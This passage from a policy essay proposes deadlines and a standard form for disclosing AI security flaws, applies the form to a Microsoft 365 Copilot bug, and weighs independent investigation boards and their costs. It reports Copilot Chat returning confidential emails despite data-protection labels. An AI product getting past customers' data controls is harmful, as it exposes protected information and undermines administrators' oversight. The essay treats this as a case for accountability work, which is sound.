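| 72 hours after it has good reason to believe that a flaw exposed customers | A notice to affected customers with the product, known dates and ways to protect themselves. The notice is public if the vendor can't contact everyone who needs to act. | Customers can replace keys or switch off a feature before anyone knows the cause. |
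| The day a fix is available | The public statement, with any unknown fields marked | Customers have to decide how urgently to update, and attackers can start studying a public patch. |
| 14 days after the fix | The control that failed and the results of tests, if not already published | The vendor has had time to look for variants and let a capable attacker try the repair. |
| 30 days after the fix | The cause in general terms, or the reason it is still unknown | Most customers have had a chance to update, and further secrecy protects few of the rest. |
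| Every 30 days until the statement is complete, and once more 90 days after the fix | New findings, corrections and the results of a repeat test | Investigations can stall, and later changes can undo a repair. |

These dates are deadlines, and a vendor should publish sooner when it has no reason to wait. After a complete server-side fix, it can usually explain the cause on the first day. It should also correct a mistake as soon as it finds one, rather than wait for the next monthly update.

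The first deadline runs from when the vendor has good reason to believe there is a problem, as the 72-hour limit in New York's RAISE Act does. Customers first reported the Copilot email bug 13 days before Microsoft posted a notice. Microsoft may have spent some of that time checking the reports, but three days would normally be enough to warn customers of a possible problem.

The 30-day limit for disclosing the cause matches the wait between a patch and full technical details in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which the team has since dropped. The statement requires less detail, since it never has to include working attack code or the exact wording of a prompt injection.

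Security teams could reasonably object that they already receive more notices than they can read. If vendors published a full statement for every minor repair, customers would miss the important ones. A vendor could publish a full statement only when customers need to act, when the product exposed data or took actions beyond what customers had allowed, or when a control that customers relied on did not work. It could put all other fixes in a monthly list, with one line for each.

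Suppose a firm uses 40 AI products and each gets five security fixes a month, 200 in total. If one fix in 20 meets the threshold, the firm receives ten full statements a month. If vendors also publish the statements in a machine-readable format, as FLARE-AI does with flaw reports, the firm can filter out those about versions and settings it doesn't use. That might leave three or four for a person to read.

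The threshold would have covered the gap in Copilot's audit log, because companies relied on the log and it didn't work. It wouldn't cover a crash that exposed nothing, or a jailbreak that let one user obtain an offensive poem.

### The Copilot email bug in this form

The table below shows the form filled in from Microsoft's notices and press statement, as reported by Office365ITPros, The Stack, TechInformed and Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. Microsoft promised administrators another update on 24 February 2026. That update doesn't appear to be public, so administrators may know more than the table shows.

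| Field | What Microsoft disclosed |
|---|---|
| Product and dates | The "work tab" of Copilot Chat in Microsoft 365, for messages in Sent Items and Drafts. Microsoft gave a start date of 21 January 2026. Whether the defect began then: not disclosed. End date: not disclosed. |
| Exposure | Copilot Chat could return confidential emails that the user had written. Microsoft said nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Number of organisations and emails: not disclosed. |
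| Control that failed | Copilot picked up messages despite their confidential labels. Microsoft later said that its data protection policies "remained intact". Why the policy did not stop Copilot: not disclosed. |
| Cause | "A code issue". What the issue was, why it affected only two folders and why tests missed it: not disclosed. |
| What changed | "A configuration update" for enterprise customers worldwide. What it changed, and whether it removed the cause: not disclosed. |
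| How Microsoft tested it | Some affected users reported that the fix worked. Microsoft's own tests: not disclosed. |
| What remains | On 20 February the fix had reached most affected environments. Any remaining weakness: not disclosed. |
| Next update | 24 February 2026. Its content: not disclosed. |

Microsoft answered every field at least in part, and did best on the products and the next update. Most of the gaps are in the fields an administrator would need to decide whether to trust the policy again. None of the missing answers would obviously have helped an attacker once the fix was in place. Several, such as the end date and the number of organisations, would have taken a few words.

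Microsoft already has a process that could have produced them. On 13 February, while the fix for the email bug was still spreading, some users couldn't reach Copilot for 28 minutes. In its outage notice, *MO1231810* (2026), Microsoft gave the start and end times to the minute, explained that the outage resulted from traffic controls it had applied while dealing with a configuration problem, and promised a more detailed post-incident report. The email bug lasted for weeks, but no such report on it appears to be public.

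The difference may come from how Microsoft decides which events to review. *Service health and continuity* reserves full post-incident reviews for disruptions that affect many organisations' use of a service. Other service incidents get a shorter closing summary with the root cause, the start and end times and the next steps. Apart from ignoring the labels, Copilot ran normally throughout the email bug, so the bug may not have counted as a disruption. Microsoft could remove much of the difference by treating security control failures as seriously as outages.

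Microsoft can also explain a software defect briefly when it chooses to. In October 2026, it told customers why people joining emergency calls on Teams, its calling and messaging service, could not always mute themselves (Microsoft, 2026). Two components did not match, so the code for muting people did not switch on when a call gained more participants. A similar sentence about the email bug could have helped administrators judge whether other folders or policies had the same problem.

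### Independent investigation

Some explanations need checking by people the vendor doesn't control. The best-known system for this is in aviation, where the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is separate from both the aircraft manufacturers and the agency that regulates them. It investigates to prevent future accidents, not to assign financial liability. It can demand records and testimony, and it usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month and a final one after a year or two. Manufacturers contribute engineers and evidence but don't write the conclusions. The NTSB can't order anyone to make changes, but the regulator has to respond to its recommendations.

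Investigators with similar powers could have questioned OpenAI's staff about the warning signs that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. They could also have tested the new safeguards themselves.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was the closest equivalent for software. It could not compel companies to give evidence, but Microsoft cooperated, and the Board's questions led Microsoft to correct the September 2023 post. But some of the Board's members worked for technology companies, and it had little protection from political change. The US Department of Homeland Security dismissed all of its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. A board for AI would be more secure if a law established it and gave its members fixed terms.

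AI failures are also harder to investigate than plane crashes, which are hard to hide and leave wreckage. A vendor may delete its logs after 30 days, or retrain the model before anyone outside the company knows there was a problem. Investigators would therefore need a rule requiring vendors to preserve the logs and the affected version of the model after a serious incident. They would also need to protect the personal conversations in those logs.

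The cost of an AI investigation board depends mostly on how many incidents it examines. The NTSB has roughly 400 staff and a budget of around $140 million a year, but it covers railways, ships, roads and pipelines as well as aircraft. An AI board could be much smaller. If each investigation took six people four months, that would be two years of work. At $300,000 per person per year, including overheads, it would cost $600,000. The researchers from METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 worth of AI models to read the evidence from the Hugging Face attack, so a similar amount would bring the total to $1 million per investigation. Twenty investigations a year would cost $20 million. Vendors would have costs too, mainly staff time and storage.

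That is affordable for a government or the largest AI companies together, but far too expensive for every flaw. The Copilot email bug probably didn't need more than a good post-incident report from Microsoft. A full investigation makes more sense when an AI system has harmed outsiders, when a failure recurs after the vendor has announced a fix, or when the vendor's account conflicts with other evidence. The Hugging Face attack would have qualified because it harmed outsiders.

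Several kinds of organisation could do the work, and each has a drawback:

| Investigator | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A new board created by law | Can demand evidence and interview staff | Needs legislation, and has to compete with AI companies for skilled people |
| An existing regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Already receives some incident reports | Staff may be less candid with an agency that can fine their employer, and it may have to examine its own mistakes |
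| CERT/CC | Has coordinated between researchers and vendors since 1988 | Cannot compel a vendor to cooperate |
| Research organisations such as METR | Understand how AI agents behave | Depend on companies for access |
| Private auditors | Can examine many companies regularly | The company usually pays them, and they mostly check compliance with set rules |

A board created by law would be best for the most serious incidents, because only compulsory powers work on a vendor that refuses to cooperate, but it would probably take years to set up. In the meantime, AI companies could agree on standard terms for outside investigators before the next incident, while none of them knows whose product will be involved. A shared fund could pay the investigators, so that no single company is their client. The investigators could choose which period and which records to examine, and could question staff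 without a manager present. The company could remove personal data, trade secrets and usable attacks from the published report, but the investigators would mark each removal and state whether it affected their conclusions.

OpenAI accepted part of this when it let in the three researchers, but OpenAI itself set the limits on what they could investigate. Terms agreed in advance would have prevented it from choosing those limits after learning what had gone wrong.
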